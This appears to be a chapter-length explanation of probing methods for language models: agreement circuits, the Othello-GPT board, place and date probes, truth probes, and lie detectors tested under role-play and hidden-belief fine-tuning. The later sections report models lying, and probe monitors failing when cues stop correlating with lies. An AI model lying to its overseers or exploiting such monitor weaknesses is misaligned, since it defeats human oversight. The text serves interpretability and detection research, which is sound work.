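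In this circuit, ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns and pass number information to later layers. An attention head in layer 13 carries that information from the subject to the position before the verb, and a single direction within the head accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 then influence the choice of verb, some towards the correct form and some away from it.

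This is much stronger evidence for a location than a probe's best layer, because it rests on interventions. It also shows that a statement such as "agreement is in layer 13" would capture little of the mechanism. The transport between two positions happens mainly in one head of that layer, but the circuit extends over 15 of the model's 16 layers. Yao and colleagues left out the first layer's feed-forward network because disabling it damaged the model in general, and they suggest that it may construct the number information.

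The location also changed during training. Pythia-1b reached 99.0% accuracy on agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000 and ended at 94.8%. At first, two heads in layer 15 did almost all the transport. By step 18,000 the head in layer 13 was the most important, and the neurons that had fed one of the layer-15 heads gradually switched to feeding the layer-13 head. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

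The number of neurons needed at the subject also tended to fall, though not steadily. In pythia-1b, the smallest set that passed 50% on both measures had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The researchers estimated these counts by interpolating between the sets they tested, whose sizes were powers of two.

Yao and colleagues don't claim that the small circuit is the complete mechanism. One of the layer-15 heads still carries some information about number, as do neurons at the preposition. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand, and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. Their results support only a narrow claim about one route that a single model uses for one kind of agreement at the end of its training.

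An ordinary probe would probably not have revealed this route. "Keys" is plural as soon as the model receives the word, so a probe on its vector could succeed at nearly every layer. The probe's scores would have given no reason to single out the layer from which the information moves to the verb, and they might have stayed the same when that layer changed from 15 to 13.

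## Probes on large language models

Yao and colleagues studied grammar in a model that generates text from left to right, but many recent probes on such models target other properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* dates the main wave of probing for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length to between 2016 and 2019. Since then, researchers have used probes to predict the location of a city, the position in a board game, whether a statement is true and whether a model is lying. Developers also have a practical use for probes that flag harmful requests. Many of these probes are still linear, so the main change is in the labels. The new labels are often harder to define than a part of speech, and they correlate with more properties that a probe could detect instead.

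### Which vector the probe receives

BERT computes each word's vector using the words on both sides, so any word's vector can contain information about the whole sentence. In a left-to-right model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round", the vector of "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, therefore probed the end of each statement. They found little difference between the vector of the full stop and that of the token before it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed the last token of a name, such as "Caspian Sea". For newspaper headlines, they got better results by adding a full stop and probing that, perhaps because its vector summarises the sentence.

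The researcher also has to choose a layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, and the probe receives that vector after one of the layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers because they expected a model to process syntax before it could evaluate a statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, measured the ratio of the separation between true and false statements to the spread within each group at every layer. In LLaMA3-8B, this ratio was highest at layer 12. Gurnee and Tegmark probed every layer and found that places and dates became easier to decode through the first half of the network, then levelled off.

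Text before the probed token can also change its vector. When Gurnee and Tegmark put a question about a place's latitude and longitude before its name, the probe's score hardly changed. One possible explanation is that training favours vectors that already contain many facts, since almost any fact about a place could help predict the text after its name. But ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the score considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat. A property that is easy to decode from a name on its own can therefore be harder to decode when random tokens precede the name.

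### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, such as "A4", and the training data contained neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games,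 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error in percent at the best layer. The last row comes from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), who probed the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
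|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 25.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4 |

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a non-linear form. The MLP probe's low error can't be due only to the probe's capacity, because the same probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network.

Nanda and colleagues found that the labels had caused the linear probe's failure. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the current player, who alternates between black and white. They relabelled the current player's discs as "mine" and the opponent's as "yours", and a linear probe then predicted the board almost perfectly.

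A two-number state shows why the old labels failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

| m | t | New label | Old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | mine | black |
| −1 | 1 | yours | white |
| 1 | −1 | mine | white |
| −1 | −1 | yours | black |

The new label depends only on m, so a linear probe can decode it. Under the old labels, a disc is black when m × t = 1, which a linear probe can't decode for the same reason it failed in the earlier example, where a state was plural when its two coordinates were equal. An MLP can learn the product, so it succeeded even with the old labels.

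This also explains the size of the linear probe's error. About 53% of the squares were empty, and Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the moves can identify them. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or about 24% of all squares. The linear probe's error was 20.4% in Li and colleagues' experiment and 25.0% when Nanda and colleagues repeated it.

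### Changing the board inside the network

Both studies tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes decode. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and changed the network's state until the MLP probe predicted black there. They used gradient steps like those of Giulianelli and colleagues at several successive layers, since later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. They then compared the changed board's N legal moves with the model's N most probable moves, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error.

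On 1,000 test positions, the model's predictions after the intervention contained 0.12 errors on average when judged against the changed board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have learned the correct moves for those boards by memorising positions.

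To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the state at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per position. Each illegal move among the top N counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal one, so this average means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the intervention.

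These experiments provide the kind of evidence that is usually missing for syntax. A program can compute the correct label of every square, and the rules determine which moves are legal on a changed board. The edits also satisfy three conditions for a representation that Levinstein and Herrmann take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the state must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. After an edit, the state is wrong about the actual game, and the model's moves fit the edited board instead.

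The decodable board doesn't fully explain how the network finds legal moves, however. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Changing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, which suggests that the shortcut and the full board both contribute. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the literature more simply, saying that the model first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, but this doesn't fit the late positions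 well.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with relative labels succeeds even on a one-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and say that the features were very similar across models.

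The case shows that when a linear probe scores low, the network may still encode the information, even linearly, under a label the researcher hasn't thought of. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A stronger probe only partly solves the problem, because the MLP probe recovered the board but did not reveal the simple form in which the network stored it. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on the label. A unit that holds the square of a distance represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing gravity.

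### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, whereas ordinary language models learn about the world from text on many subjects. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether linear probes could recover locations and dates from the activations of the Llama-2 models. They ran tens of thousands of place names, names of historical figures, artwork titles and headlines through each model, then fitted ridge regressions to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and the date of each other item. Gupta and colleagues had found in 2015 that location was the easiest numeric attribute to predict from static word vectors, but they tested far fewer places.

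The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains. The error in the last two columns is the share of other names whose predictions are closer to a name's correct point than that name's own prediction. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. A "block" is a country, state, borough, century, decade or year, depending on the dataset.

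| Names | R², linear | R², MLP | Error, block in training data | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
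| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The MLP hardly improved on the linear probe, so the coordinates can be decoded linearly. But the probe might have learned where places are from its training data instead of reading their locations from the model. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could learn that the "France" feature means a latitude of about 46 degrees, and place both Paris and Marseille there. It would get a high R² for the world even though the model represented no geography beyond each place's country.

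Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model had only country features by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. If it did, the probe would have no latitude for the missing country. The error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents relative location and that the probe memorises the conversion to degrees. A feature for a larger region, such as southern Europe, could produce a similar result. Within New York City, the probe did only slightly better than chance on boroughs it hadn't been trained on. Probes for dates generalised much better, with almost no loss for historical figures.

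A high R² doesn't show that the model uses these coordinates, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They therefore looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. When they fixed the activation of one such neuron at different values, Llama-2-7b changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book appeared. This is evidence of use, but only from one neuron and three examples. In their other test, they set a neuron's activation to zero and listed the words whose prediction worsened most. For one "space" neuron, the list is mostly about climates, and for another it includes "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna, which is consistent with a neuron that represents location. For one "time" neuron, most of the affected words are the beginnings of album titles, so the neuron may respond to release dates, but it also seems to do something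 else.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a probe that can fit a curve or a curved surface. A linear probe for release dates fits a direction along which the years line up in order. If the vectors for successive years follow a bend, the probe measures only their positions along that direction and misses the rest of the shape. The good linear scores therefore don't rule out a curved representation.

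### Truth and negation

Probing for truth is harder than probing for places, because many features of a sentence correlate with its truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained MLP probes on statements about topics such as animals and companies, and the probes did well on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, then added "not" to some of the test statements. The table gives accuracy in percent at the fourth-to-last layer, with chance at about 50.

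| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training on the other topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

With an accuracy of 37.3%, the probe was systematically wrong about negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general. Many other features would pass the original test, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and contains no negation". Researchers can't easily rule them all out, because they can only train on statements whose truth they can label with confidence.

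Contrast-consistent search, a method of Burns and colleagues, avoids labels. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. The loss for a pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

But a probe that always gives 1 to the sentence without "not" and 0 to the other has a loss of zero without distinguishing true sentences from false ones. Burns and colleagues had normalised the vectors to prevent this. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method with the same normalisation, the probes still learned this solution in two of the three layers they report. At the fourth layer from the end, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without negation and 0.012 for those with it. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across their runs.

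Bürger and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation of why labelled probes fail on negation. They approximate the vector of a statement as

h = μ + τg + τpq

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction q does so for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones.

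Suppose g = (1, 0), q = (0, 1.5) and μ = 0. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would learn a direction such as g + q = (1, 1.5).

| Statement | Vector | Score along (1, 1.5) | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

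The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If q were as long as the general direction g, the probe would give every negated statement a score of zero and do no better than chance on them. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe separate g from q. In LLaMA3-8B, g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

This account alone does not explain the last column of Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since those probes did train on some negated statements. The likely reason is that there were too few. For scientific facts, the training data contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so ignoring negation added very little to the probe's training error. Bürger and colleagues instead used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from each topic.

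They also report that the general direction works for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or", and that their classifier detected the model's own lies with 94% accuracy. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose one with more than two classes. The extra classes would help with statements such as "France is hexagonal", which Levinstein and Herrmann cite as hard to label true or false.

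### Lies under role-play

A lie detector has to work on false statements that the model itself produces, often because of something in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on answers from three language models. The models answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant, even if it fit the character.

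The raw data has an obvious flaw. True answers always follow the assistant prompt and false ones a character prompt, so a probe could get every answer right by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this version. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers built three more datasets, in which a suspected cue points the opposite way from truth:

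| Suspected cue | How the false answer gets the cue |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, which a scoring rule rewards, so another wrong answer becomes more likely |
| Belief of the character | The prompt says that a character privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" |

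Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Its robustness to instructions is partly a product of its training data, which separated that cue from truth. The result is stronger support for their recommendation about training data than for the new probe as a general lie detector, since a cue outside the three tests could still cause errors.

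Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes. When a prompt induced the lies, all four detectors improved with model capability across 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney could verify in the models' written reasoning. A detector that judged this reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney notes that this is partly because the study selected beliefs that appear in the reasoning.

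Researchers also need to compare a probe with asking the model directly. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included lies that the models had been fine-tuned to tell. Its best method, which asks a model trained to be honest, reached 0.88. A truth probe that scores below these figures on the same data would add little accuracy, though it could still use less compute.

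### What a detector needs

A linear probe takes far less computation than having a second model check the conversation. On LLaMA3-8B, the probe uses 4,096 weights, one for each activation in its input, and the model has already computed those activations while processing the text. A second model of the same size uses about 8 billion weights for each token, roughly two million times as many.

A probe is therefore useful as a first filter even if many of its alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve harmful use, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. But a slower classifier then has to check about 1,100 conversations instead of 100,000. If a change in the users' language or topics raised the false alarm rate to 5%, the number to check would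 rise to about 5,100.

For this purpose, the developer doesn't need to know whether the model uses the property. The probe could rely on a by-product that has no effect on the output, as long as the by-product stays correlated with harmful use in the conversations the probe will screen. For a claim about mechanism, the probe's accuracy can be modest, but changing the representation must change the output in the predicted way. Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models and showed that a probe's score can be a weak predictor of behaviour. The lie detectors failed to meet the weaker requirement of stable correlation, since the properties they relied on stopped correlating with lying when the prompts changed.

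Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 on new questions from the same task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type, such as a different arithmetic task, and to 0.65 on tasks of different types. For both models they tested, the probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but an AUROC of 0.65 would be too low for most detectors.

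To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, they intervened on the model's state, but not along the probe's weights. A classifier's weights also cancel out noise, so they don't have to point from one class's average to the other's. In the LEACE example, the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) belong to one class, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) to the other. The weights (−1, 1) separate them perfectly, with scores of 1 and −1, although the class averages differ only in the second coordinate. Steering along these weights would also change the first coordinate, which has the same average in both classes.

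Mehrafarin and Konstas instead built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average failed state from the average successful state. They rotated the last state of a prompt that asks for a direct answer toward this direction. LLaMA's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. However, they used the correct answer to classify states as successful or failed, so the direction may largely contain that answer. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The experiment shows that these states can determine the output, but not that the model uses a general "correct reasoning" direction across questions.

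### Recurrent models again

Nearly all of these results come from transformers. Newer recurrent language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next, as an LSTM does, and also produce a vector for each token at every layer. Researchers can probe either the state or the token vectors, and the choice matters because a fact from much earlier in the text might be decodable from the state but not from the current token's vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transferring interpretability methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.
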